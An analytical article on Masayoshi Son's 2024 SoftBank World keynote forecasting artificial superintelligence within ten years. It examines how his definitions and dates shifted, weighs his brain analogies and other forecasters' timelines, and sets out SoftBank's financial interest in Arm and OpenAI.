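# Masayoshi Son's SoftBank World 2024 keynote on artificial superintelligence

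## What Son told SoftBank's customers on 3 October 2024

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Japanese holding company that invests in technology businesses. On 3 October 2024 he told an audience of corporate customers in Tokyo that an artificial intelligence 10,000 times more intelligent than humans would exist within ten years. He calls such a system artificial superintelligence (ASI). He also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two to three years, and described the household work he expected AI to take over soon.

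Son was 67 and had a long record of large bets. Daniel (2024), writing in *Fortune*, traced his career from a video game company, which he sold to the electronics maker Kyocera, to investing billions of dollars in start-ups. One of them, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, brought enormous returns. Bloomberg's *SoftBank’s Son Sees AI Running Households in a Few Years*, published on the day of the speech, called his company Japan's biggest technology investor and noted that his taste for bold predictions had produced outsized losses and wins. Superintelligence was by then the company's declared purpose. In *CEO Message*, his letter in that year's annual report, Son (2024) wrote under the heading of realising ASI "for the Evolution of Humanity". Quartz reported that he had told the shareholders' meeting in June that he believed he was born to make superintelligence come true.

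Son, who runs SoftBank Group, gave the October keynote at SoftBank World, a yearly event for business customers held by the group's Japanese telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp. Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank Corp., also gave a keynote that day. Another group company, SB C&S Corp., co-hosted the two-day event, according to *Masayoshi Son’s Keynote in SoftBank World 2024*, SoftBank Group's webcast page for the speech. SoftBank World is also a trade show. SoftBank (2023) reported that thousands of people visited the exhibition hall the year before, when partner companies showed their AI products there and the event returned in person for the first time since 2019.

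At the 2023 event, Son asked the audience to raise their hands if they used ChatGPT almost every day for work. Fewer than one in ten did, and he told the others to "be repentant and rethink your life", according to The Japan Times (2023). An earlier report in The Japan Times (2023) described him waving his arms in frustration at a figure he had just quoted, that more than 70% of companies in Japan had banned generative AI or were considering a ban. In 2024 he was again speaking to managers whose firms he thought dangerously slow, and his forecast gave them a reason to hurry. He returned in July 2025 for a session with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which is recorded in SoftBank Group's *A Special Session with Masayoshi Son and Sam Altman at SoftBank World* (2025). In July 2026 he spoke there about AI fifteen years ahead, according to the Japanese trade site ケータイ Watch (2026).

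### The two forecasts

Most AI systems before the current generation did one kind of job, such as recognising faces or translating text. An AGI would not have that limit. SoftBank's *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023), an explainer for customers, defines AGI as AI with "human-like, general-purpose intelligence". At the June 2024 shareholders' meeting, Son put AGI at one to ten times human intelligence. AI News (2024) reported that he compared the upper end to a human "genius", perhaps ten times as capable as an average person. He called ASI "a totally different story", at 10,000 times human intelligence. Researchers generally use AGI to mean a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and ASI to mean one that far exceeds them, without specifying a multiple.

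In October 2024, Son predicted that AGI would arrive in two or three years and that AI would significantly outperform humans within a decade (Hemmadi, 2024, *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son says human-level AI is a few years away*). Bloomberg observed that he had moved his expectation for AGI forward. A LinkedIn post by SoftBank Group quotes him as saying "I firmly believe" that AI will reach a level "10,000 times greater than human intellect" within ten years. His dates leave seven or eight years to get from AGI to that level.

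SoftBank's customer material was more guarded than Son's keynote. An explainer that SoftBank (2024) posted in July, less than three months before the keynote, described AGI and ASI as "still hypothetical technologies" that "may be realized in the not-too-distant future". Son, who said "I firmly believe", was much more confident than his company's own editors, as well as outside sceptics.

The accounts of the October speech contain little on what a superintelligence would do, apart from a comparison between the growth of AI models and the fixed number of connections in a human brain. Son had said more earlier in the year. In June he spoke of ASI models working together like the neurons of a brain, and of help against disease, war and even a meteor strike. In his letter to shareholders in SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2024* (2024), the Japanese edition of the annual report, he also placed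 ASI about ten years off and called the coming decade especially important in the 200,000 years of human history. He wrote that smart robots connected to an ASI would take over manufacturing, logistics, construction and housework.

### The questions to o1

Son's evidence was o1, an OpenAI model that anyone in the hall could use through a ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI had released an early version three weeks before the speech, and Son praised its ability to reason.

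A language model writes text in small pieces, choosing each one based on all the text so far. Earlier chatbots usually started on the answer at once. This worked well when the answer was a familiar fact or a familiar kind of paragraph, but badly for problems with many steps, where the first line of the answer may depend on the last calculation. Users had found that they could get better results by telling a chatbot to go step by step, and OpenAI built this into the training of o1. The model attempted large numbers of problems, writing out its working before each answer, and the training strengthened the patterns of working that led to good answers. A model trained this way, called a "reasoning model", can divide a problem into parts, try one approach, drop it and try another before it answers. The user sees at most a summary of the working. Longer working takes longer to write, so the user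 waits longer for the answer.

Son told the audience that he had asked o1 difficult questions in the hope of stumping it, and had received good responses within 45 seconds. Bloomberg reported that two of the questions were how to increase his savings to 100 million yen (about $680,000) and how to extend the range of electric car batteries. Son is one of the richest men in Japan, so he may have chosen the first question because his listeners would want to know the answer.

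The anecdote is weak evidence for the forecast. The reports do not include the answers, so the only judgment of them is Son's. They also do not mention a comparison with an older model, which might have given passable answers to both questions in a few seconds. Answers to Son's questions are also harder to check than those in mathematics and programming, where reasoning models made their clearest early gains. Testing savings advice would mean following it for some years, and only a specialist could tell whether a plausible paragraph on battery range contained a real idea or summarized published engineering. The story does show why Son was impressed at the time. In October 2024, a chatbot that stops to work through a problem was new to most people, and it was a real change in method.

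### Agents in the household

Son then moved from o1 to agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task for someone through a series of actions. Asked about dinner, a chatbot only replies with a recipe, whereas an agent would check what is in the house, order the missing ingredients, pay for them and deal with the shop if something was out of stock. Miyakawa later spoke of agents' "ability to think and act independently" in SoftBank's *AI Agents Will Create True Value as “Digital Labor”* (2025).

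According to Bloomberg, Son expected AI to soon monitor family members' health and call the doctor when needed, shop for groceries, make reservations, identify the best investments and tutor young children. He imagined personal agents that understand their users' emotions and treat their users' happiness as their greatest reward.

Some of these jobs are much harder than others. A wrong grocery order does little harm and is easy to fix. An agent that watches over an elderly parent has to work all day from incomplete signals, and it can fail by missing an illness or by calling the doctor so often that the family switches it off. Investing is hard because the best choice depends on how much risk the household can bear, and the agent has to learn that from people who may not know it themselves. The reports don't include separate dates for each task.

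Housekeepers, nurses, tutors and financial advisers of ordinary ability already do everything in Son's household forecast, so it doesn't require a superintelligence. An AI would mainly need to be reliable and have access to the family's accounts and appliances. The forecast therefore belongs with the first date Son gave, or even earlier. Even if it came true in full, it would not support his claim about ASI. Press summaries tended to combine the two forecasts, which made the one about ASI look more concrete than it was.

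Son also said that agents would have to talk to one another, and that complex tasks would involve negotiation between them. His two examples were settling the price of a service and making sure that a bath is full and at the right temperature when the user wants it. Many homes in Japan already have a water heater that fills the tub to a set temperature at the press of a button. The agents would add coordination. One would use the user's calendar and location to work out when she will be home, another would control the heater, and a third might limit the electricity bill. Their goals in this example are nearly the same, but they would still have to agree on a time and revise it if her train is late.

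Negotiating a price is different because the buyer's and seller's agents work for people with opposed interests. Neither household gains much over the old arrangement if both agents bargain equally well, and if one agent is better, its household gains at the other's expense. Each agent also needs instructions on what it may concede and what it must keep private, such as the highest price its user would pay. According to Bloomberg, Son concluded from his examples that all this communication between machines would need more connectivity and more chips, including chips with technology from Arm, the chip designer that SoftBank controls.

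### Miyakawa's keynote

Miyakawa gave the customers the same forecast on the same day, in milder terms. SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* quotes him as saying that "within a few years we may reach AGI" and that within ten years "we may even realize ASI". He used the same multiples, ten and 10,000. He also said that people would no longer be able to measure intelligence with known methods such as IQ tests, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as definite as 10,000.

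Miyakawa's version shows how unusual SoftBank's definition of AGI is. In his 2023 keynote he had said that the singularity, which SoftBank's account explains as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence, might come by 2025. In 2024 he thought AI might already have reached it, yet he still placed AGI a few years in the future. Those two statements contradict each other if AGI has its ordinary meaning of AI at roughly the human level. They are consistent only if AGI means ten times the human level, the top of the range Son had given in June, because AI could then surpass people and still fall short of AGI. A smaller discrepancy is that the English account has Miyakawa comparing AI with "humanity" and "humankind", while Son's remarks in June, as AI News reported them, compared it with an average person. Ten times one person and ten times the whole species would be very different predictions,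 but the difference in wording may be due only to translation.

Most of the talk was a warning to firms that were avoiding AI. Miyakawa opened with nineteenth-century Britain, which he said was the centre of the world in trade, capital and territory but held back its own car industry for about thirty years. Its laws made a pedestrian with a red flag walk ahead of every motor vehicle, to protect jobs in stagecoaches and railways. He saw the same attitude in companies reluctant to use AI.

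The parallel is looser than he made it sound. Parliament passed the red flag rule in 1865 to control heavy steam engines on the roads, two decades before Karl Benz patented his motor car, and freed light vehicles from such restrictions in 1896. These laws therefore held back the petrol car for about ten years, not thirty. They also applied to everyone, whereas the firms of Miyakawa's listeners had decided for themselves to hold back. A company may have sound reasons for that, such as the risk that staff paste confidential material into an outside service. The example is a stronger argument against a government ban on AI than against a manager's decision to wait a year.

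Miyakawa then argued that the number of employees who can use AI well will affect a company's competitiveness, and that managers who know how to direct these new resources will have an advantage. SoftBank's own projects included call centres without waiting times, financial services free of fraud, and software that drafts briefing papers for meetings. The company was also building AI data centres, securing power for them and reworking its mobile network to carry AI traffic. Some of the customers he was urging to adopt AI would presumably use that infrastructure.

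### What remains of the speech

SoftBank released Son's keynote as a video in Japanese and English, available to registered viewers until 8 November 2024. The webcast page carries a standard notice that the material reflects views at the time and may contain forward-looking statements that prove inaccurate. The best written source for the "10,000 times" sentence is SoftBank Group's LinkedIn post. StartupTalky reposted the same text, so it is not independent confirmation.

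There are also fewer independent press accounts than there appear to be, because some retell others. Bloomberg's is the fullest. It includes the household agents, the bath and the questions to o1, but the only forecast date it gives is the one for AGI. Hemmadi's item in the Canadian business publication *The Logic* is a short digest that credits Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. Benzinga's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son Predicts Artificial Superintelligence Within A Decade* circulated the forecast to retail investors and credits a report in the *Observer* from the day after the speech. Benzinga produced the item with its own text-generating software, under a human editor, and it should count as a retelling of the *Observer* with some market background added. In its version, Son claims that ASI would be 10,000 times "more powerful" than human intelligence, where SoftBank's post has "greater".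 Oliver Matthew, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, discussed the event on Bloomberg on the day of the speech. CLSA (2024) summarised his view that SoftBank had stepped into the AI elevator but was still at the bottom, with Son looking at least fifteen years ahead.

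## What "10,000 times" means and how the dates moved

Son used the figure 10,000 with a different meaning seven years before the Tokyo keynote. In February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade show in Barcelona, that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ of 10,000, against 100 for the average person. Those figures, from Reuters' *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017), make a ratio of 100 to one. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported the same speech as a forecast of 1,000 times the average. Son repeated the IQ figure in Saudi Arabia that October and put a genius at 200, according to *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017).

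Son first gave a date for AGI at SoftBank World in October 2023, Reuters reported, and said he thought he was the only person who expected it within a decade. His predicted dates have mostly moved closer since then.

| Forecast made | AGI | ASI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | No date | IQ of 10,000 in about 30 years | An average person's IQ of 100 |
| October 2023 | Within 10 years, 10 times | In about 20 years, 10,000 times | All human intelligence added together |
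| June 2024 | In 3 to 5 years, 1 to 10 times | In about 10 years, 10,000 times | One person for AGI, any genius for ASI |
| 3 October 2024 | In 2 to 3 years | Within 10 years, 10,000 times | "Human intellect" |
| 29 October 2024 | No date reported | By 2035, 10,000 times | A human brain |
| June 2026 | No date reported | Within 2 years | Not stated |

Press versions of these dates differ a little. For the June 2024 forecast, AI News gave 2030 and 2035. The official Japanese transcript of the shareholders' meeting, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), puts AGI three to five years away, between mid-2027 and mid-2029. The 29 October entry comes from a conference in Riyadh where Son was also arguing for enormous investment, which Bridge reported for Reuters in *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*.

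### From all of humanity to one person

Son's predicted dates moved a few years closer, while his standard for AGI fell enormously. In October 2023 he defined AGI as ten times the intelligence of the whole human species. Eight months later he defined it as between one and ten times the intelligence of a single person. If intelligence could be added up across eight billion people, the first standard would equal 80 billion people's worth, at least eight billion times the second.

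The bar for ASI dropped as well. The 2023 forecast, 10,000 times the "sum total" of human intelligence, would equal 80 trillion people's worth. The June 2024 version, 10,000 times a genius, would equal only 100,000 people's worth if a genius counts as ten ordinary people. Son said in June 2024 that he did not mean the combined output of 10,000 people, so he would probably reject this kind of addition. But the 2023 forecast depends on it, because a "sum total" requires adding up people's intelligence.

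Son did not tell the shareholders that he had changed his definition. In the same talk he said that AGI would overtake the wisdom of all humankind in less than ten years, which sounds like the older definition. The word "humanity" in SoftBank's account of Miyakawa's keynote may therefore be left over from 2023 rather than chosen by a translator.

Son explained the earlier date by telling the June 2024 meeting that his public forecast of AGI "within ten years" had been deliberately conservative and that he really expected it sooner. Two years later, in a CNBC interview that Griffin (2026) quotes, he said of his ten-year forecast for ASI that he was "trying to be conservative because people get shocked". He said he had privately expected four years and now expected two. 凤凰网科技's *超级智能”两年内到来？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, has the same figures.

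Four years from October 2024 is October 2028, and two years from June 2026 is June 2028. By this account, his private date hardly moved, while his public one came forward by about six years. The ten-year forecast is the one that should be tested, because he was prepared to defend it in public and nobody can check a private belief that a forecaster reveals afterwards.

### Goldfish, synapses and networks of AGIs

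Son argues for so large a gap by comparing people with goldfish. He opened his 2023 keynote with a picture of a goldfish and asked whether it could learn the letters "abc", according to *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a newsletter about entrepreneurs from Kita City, a Tokyo ward. He said intelligence has a hardware side, the number of neurons, and a software side, which is learning. A goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. An AI 10,000 times beyond humanity would therefore be as far beyond us as we are beyond a goldfish, whereas most people might imagine the gap between a person and a monkey. The comparison explains why he thinks people can't picture an ASI, since a goldfish has no idea at all of spelling.

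In his 2024 keynote, Son compared the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, with a language model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In his view, the two are equivalent. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Son said that this number would not change even in 1,000 years. Bloomberg quoted him as saying that parameters were growing "at a furious pace". If the number of synapses is fixed and the number of parameters keeps growing, parameters must eventually outnumber synapses by any given multiple.

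Son also used his June 2024 image of AI models joined like neurons to explain how an ASI would form, as a network of many AGIs. *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024) compares this with human history, in which geniuses such as Leonardo da Vinci and Albert Einstein sparked new ways of thinking. AGIs would stimulate one another in the same way, but much faster.

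The goldfish ratio is about right as a count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8.6 million, a reasonable figure for a small fish. But neuron counts do not track intelligence across species. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2014 that an African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's. Most of those are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and humans have more neurons than elephants in the cerebral cortex. Counting only cortical neurons does not solve the problem, though, because the long-finned pilot whale has roughly twice as many as humans and is not more intelligent. The goldfish argument also leaves out learning, which Son had just named as half of intelligence.

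Son made a similar comparison in 2017, when he predicted that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than the brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion (Total Telecom, 2017). Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, more than twice the brain's actual number of neurons, yet nobody considers the bare chip intelligent. The two counts are not equivalent, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, while a transistor is only a switch.

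The synapse comparison has the same weakness. Parameter count is a poor guide to capability even among language models. DeepMind showed in 2022 that its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed its older Gopher, with 280 billion, because Chinchilla had trained on far more text. The o1 model that impressed Son, his best example, owed its progress to training in step-by-step working rather than to growth in parameters. More synapses do not mean more intelligence in people either. Small children have considerably more of them than adults, and the brain removes the surplus as they become more capable. Taken literally, the analogy would also require an ASI with 10,000 times 100 trillion parameters, or a billion billion. The largest language models with a published size had around a trillion in 2024, so model size would have to quadruple every year to close that gap in ten years.

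The idea of linked AGIs is more interesting because it describes a process that could produce growth. A brain can understand things although no single neuron can, so a network can have abilities that its parts lack. But the parts in Son's picture are already as clever as people, so the closest existing example is a university or a large company. Such organisations achieve things that no member could alone, mostly by dividing up the work, yet nobody would call a physics department of 1,000 people 1,000 times smarter than a physicist. AGIs might do better because, as software, they could copy themselves and share what they learn almost instantly. How much better is unknown, and nothing in the argument supports the figure of 10,000 in particular.

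By June 2026, Son had put forward another process, in which AI models design their successors. Quartz (2026) reported him as saying that an AI model was designing a future OpenAI model, and that such successors would become "exponentially smarter than all of us". Many AI researchers take this possibility seriously, but it doesn't imply a specific multiple such as 10,000.

### A number Son chose himself

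Son told shareholders in June 2024 that he had decided by himself that ASI equals 10,000 times human intelligence. He said he believed he was the only person to name a multiple, and that even Wikipedia did not have one. A hundred times would also do, he said, since a genius would be equally unable to compete with either. He just pictured it as about 10,000, according to SoftBank Group's transcript.

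In October 2026, the host of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone asked Son about "10,000 times" and whether the timetable had sped up. He answered that AI would undoubtedly become a thousand times smarter, however one defined it, but gave no date in that answer, according to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

The sensible claim behind the number is that AI will surpass every human by so much that competing becomes pointless. People could test that claim field by field, without any multiple. But Son sometimes takes the figure more literally. In his 2024 letter he wrote that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, as though making AI 10,000 times more intelligent would make crashes 10,000 times rarer.

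No accepted scale gives "10,000 times smarter" a meaning. IQ, the scale Son used in 2017, ranks people against one another. Test designers set the average at 100 and make every 15 points one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. About one person in 76 billion would score 200, Son's figure for a genius, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare it with. Ratios of IQ scores are also meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, which is the same reason 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. In Glide's *SoftBank’s Masa Son predicts AGI within a few years* (2024), Alfredo Gemma, chief technology officer of Elerian AI, made the broader objection that intelligence has no accepted definition because there are many types of it.

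The forecast could be tested on a single ability, but the result would depend on which one. In arithmetic, it came true many decades ago, when computers passed 10,000 times human speed. For other abilities, such as judging whether a joke will offend a particular friend, it is hard to say what even twice as good would mean, so the forecast can't be checked.

### The growth rate that the forecast requires

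Suppose a proper scale did exist and AI stood at the human level in October 2024. To grow 10,000-fold in ten years, AI would have to improve about 2.5-fold each year (the tenth root of 10,000). It would double every nine months, a little more than 13 times in all. Son's actual schedule is steeper if AGI arrives at the bottom of his range. AI would then go from human level to 10,000 times that level in the seven or eight years after AGI, growing about 3.4-fold a year and doubling roughly every seven months. If it started from ten times human level, it would need only the nine-month pace.

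Some measures of AI do grow this fast. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year and a 10,000-fold increase in four years, which is also how long Son says he privately expected it to take.

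This is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. A ten-hour task is not ten times as hard as a one-hour task, and finishing it does not take ten times the intelligence. The tasks models can complete have grown from one hour to 27 since March 2025, and it would be odd to call the models 27 times smarter. A further 10,000-fold rise would bring them to tasks of 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of one person's full-time work. That would be extraordinary, but a firm of 135 people works the same number of hours in a year. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, where progress has been unusually quick, and its measure requires success only half the time, which is a low standard for many jobs.

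METR's trend does support the weaker claim that doublings every few months can happen in AI and have continued for some time, so being exponential does not by itself make Son's schedule absurd.

### The AGI window opens

The first of Son's 2024 deadlines, two to three years from the keynote, falls between October 2026 and October 2027, so it can already be tested in part. In June 2024 he described AGI as surpassing people in every direction, including ways of thinking, wisdom and knowledge. At the low end of his range, AI would have to equal an ordinary person in every area.

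Mathematics is the best evidence that he was right. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The problems proved with AI included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Few professional mathematicians have solved a problem of this rank, so in this field AI has gone well beyond the ordinary person and into what Son would call genius.

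AI agents' best score on paid freelance work also rose 16-fold in about a year. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which means the best model still fell short on nearly three projects in five.

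The research group Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that no model met the standard the group expects of employees on any task. Graded against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a small test by one employer with high standards, and most people would fail it too, but Epoch AI's staff do this work every day and are not geniuses in Son's sense.

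These results are compatible. A proof is either correct or not, so a model can try thousands of approaches until one passes the check. A research report has no such check, so its author has to judge what matters and recognize a poor first draft. AI in December 2026 is therefore far above almost everyone in some intellectual work and below a competent employee in other work. Son's definition of AGI must be met in every area, so by that definition AGI has not arrived. His deadline is ten months away, and at the past year's pace of progress it is a reasonable bet, which it was not in 2024.

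### What other forecasters expect

Other forecasts are hard to compare with Son's because each defines the milestone differently. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. This test is harder than Son's lowest level of AGI, since falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail it, but far easier than his ASI. Even so, both medians fall more than a decade after his deadline for ASI. Respondents answered in April and May, before most of the summer and autumn results in mathematics.

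Those results changed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026). Matching the best experts is roughly the top of Son's range for AGI, the genius, so Patel's date for that level is about three years later than Son's.

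The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning a rapid burst of progress that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, five or six years after Son's public date for a machine 10,000 times smarter than humans, even though an AI that automates all work need not be much smarter than the people it replaces.

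## The forecast and SoftBank's money

Son ties the forecast to SoftBank's business. At the June 2024 shareholders' meeting, he said the group's mission was to evolve humanity by bringing about ASI. He said he had made up his mind on 11 June 2023 and then spent a year asking himself whether SoftBank could really do it. He now saw everything the company had done in 44 years as a warm-up. According to SoftBank Group's transcript, he told shareholders that dividends, share buybacks and even the past year's gain of 20 trillion yen were rounding errors next to the mission.

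### Why agents would need Arm

Arm, the British company at the centre of this plan, designs processors and licenses the designs to other firms. Those firms pay a fee and usually a royalty on each chip, so SoftBank gains from almost any rise in the number of chips the world uses. Bloomberg reported that Son predicted in the October keynote that agents would increase that number. An agent that haggles over a price does some of its computing in a data centre and some on a phone or an appliance, and Arm licenses designs for both.

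Son also wrote in his 2024 letter that power shortages could become the biggest bottleneck for AI. Arm's designs use little power, and he told the June meeting that Microsoft, Google and Amazon roughly halved their power consumption when they replaced Intel and AMD processors with Arm-based ones.

More agents would certainly mean more computing, but Arm could receive only a modest share of the money even if agents spread as fast as Son hoped. Most of the heavy calculation in AI happens on graphics processors, which Nvidia designs itself, while Arm's designs go into the general-purpose processors beside them. Device makers can also use RISC-V, an open standard that requires no licence fee, instead of Arm's technology.

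### The page Son reads every morning

Son judges SoftBank by its net asset value, the market value of what it owns minus its net debt. He gave shareholders the example of someone whose shares have risen from 1 million to 2 million yen and who owes 300,000 yen, which leaves that person worth 1.7 million. He told them to forget the income statement and the balance sheet. Every morning he reads a single page of these values, which a generative AI system prepares by eight o'clock.

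SoftBank reported a net loss of 228 billion yen for the year to March 2024. But the single page showed a net asset value of 34 trillion yen (about $215 billion), up from 14 trillion. In his letter, Son dated the lower figure to the end of March 2023 and the higher one to 20 June 2024.

Son attributed the gain to Arm. SoftBank had bought the company in 2016 for 3.3 trillion yen, about 40% above the market price, and Son put the return by June 2024 at 24.6 trillion yen. Arm now made up more than half of the group's holdings. However, some of the increase came from a change in how SoftBank measured Arm's value. Until Arm listed its shares in September 2023, SoftBank valued it at close to the purchase price, so several years of growth appeared in a single year. The new value was also based on trading in a small part of the company, because SoftBank had kept about 90% of the shares. It could not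 have sold a stake of that size without driving the price down.

The stock market valued SoftBank at only 14 trillion yen, 59% below its net asset value and well below the 22 trillion that Son gave for the Arm shares alone. He complained of a "Masayoshi Son discount" and said he had thought several times about taking the company private. Shares in holding companies usually trade for less than the assets behind them, because of taxes on a sale, head office costs and doubts about how managers will use the money. This discount was unusually wide, and it had little to do with scepticism about AI, since investors were paying full price for Arm shares when they bought them directly but much less for an interest in Arm through a company run by Son.

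### The deals he missed

Son also told the shareholders about investments he had missed. In 2016, a month after buying Arm, he invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to his house in California and spent four hours in the garden trying to persuade him to sell. Son wanted to take Nvidia private, merge it with Arm and leave Huang in charge, with 10% of the shares instead of 2.5%. Huang would not agree. SoftBank later bought about 5% of Nvidia on the market and sold it for two to four times what it had paid. It then agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for a deal that would have given SoftBank about 10% of the combined company, but regulators objected and the plan ended. Son estimated in June 2024 that such a stake would have been worth 45 trillion yen, more than SoftBank's net asset value.

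Son had also talked one to one with Altman about investing 1 trillion yen in OpenAI, before Microsoft invested more than 1 trillion. Altman chose Microsoft, and Son told the meeting that this had been the right decision for Altman.

These stories are evidence that Son saw the importance of AI chips early, since few people were trying to buy Nvidia for that reason in 2016. They are also a reason to be cautious about investing based on his forecasts. He was right about Nvidia but sold the shares anyway, partly because the Vision Funds, SoftBank's start-up investment funds, needed to report better results.

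### Customers in Tokyo, financiers in Riyadh

SoftBank finally invested in OpenAI the week of the keynote, contributing $500 million to a $6.6 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. That amounts to about 0.3% of the shares. Bloomberg noted that Son praised OpenAI's o1 model at length in the speech without mentioning the investment. The omission was minor, because OpenAI had announced the round the day before. But his listeners were managers deciding which AI products to buy, and mentioning the investment would have helped them judge his praise.

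He was more open about money on 29 October, when he spoke to business and finance leaders in Riyadh. He said ASI would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and that he was saving up "so I can make the next big move". Bridge reported that he gave no details. Son also called Nvidia undervalued because he expected the industry to spend so much on data centres and chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had put $45 billion into the first Vision Fund, so his audience included past and potential investors. In January 2025 he joined the heads of OpenAI and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres.

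### Reception

Bloomberg said the October keynote gave "one of the most aggressive timelines" yet for the adoption of AI, referring to Son's new prediction about household agents rather than the 10,000-fold forecast he had made four months earlier. His remarks at the June meeting had made a bigger impression. The Japan Times called them his "most grandiose pronouncements" since SoftBank began repairing its finances after a run of badly timed start-up investments, and found him more energised and more reflective than he had been in years.

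SoftBank's shares were up about 2.7% on the day of the speech. Tokyo's Nikkei index rose about 2% that day, and investors were also reacting to news of the OpenAI round, so little of the gain can have come from the keynote. The share price in the surrounding months is just as hard to interpret. It reached a record in July, a few weeks after the shareholders' meeting, then fell steeply, and in October it was still up almost 40% for the year.

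Oliver Matthew, the CLSA analyst who placed SoftBank at the bottom of the AI elevator, treated the speech as a statement of strategy. He observed that Son had moved on "from AGI to ASI" and had invested in more than 400 companies, expecting AI to benefit them (CLSA, 2024). He did not assess whether ASI would arrive on time, which an equity analyst does not need to do to value the company.

### Who gains if investors believe it

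Sceptics can object that Son profits from belief in the forecast, whether or not it comes true. Investors who expect a superintelligence within ten years will also expect enormous demand for chips, and will pay more for Arm shares. That raises SoftBank's net asset value, which lets it borrow more. SoftBank aims to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times. If holdings worth 100 yen double in price, the debt limit rises from 25 yen to 50, and Son can spend the difference on more AI companies.

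His record strengthens the objection. He directed $16 billion to WeWork, an office rental company that went bankrupt, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026). Daniel put the Vision Fund's losses at $27 billion in the year to March 2022 and $32 billion in the next. By March 2024 the first fund had gained $16.7 billion over its lifetime and the second had lost $19.3 billion, and SoftBank still held hundreds of loss-making start-ups. But Alibaba and Arm made up for many failures.

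Son's financial interests, including his ownership of a chip designer, don't make the forecast false. But they would have given him a reason to make it even if he privately doubted it, so outsiders can learn little from the fact that he made it.

In October 2024, Son had only partly staked SoftBank on his forecast, so its investments were limited evidence that he believed it. The $500 million for OpenAI was about 0.25% of SoftBank's net asset value in June. Arm was a much larger stake, but Son had bought it eight years earlier, when it mostly designed chips for phones and he thought superintelligence was decades away. SoftBank's investments later became much stronger evidence of his belief.

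### $64.6 billion

Son wrote "I am going all in" in his June 2025 letter, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*. By then SoftBank had committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI, which he expected to become the world's most valuable company. He predicted that within ten years a few ASI companies would generate value equal to at least 5% of global GDP, perhaps with profit margins near 50%, and he wanted SoftBank to be one of them.

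SoftBank paid $22.5 billion of this in December 2025, which took its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank paid the last $10 billion on 1 October 2026, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). That total is 129 times the sum Son left out of his keynote.

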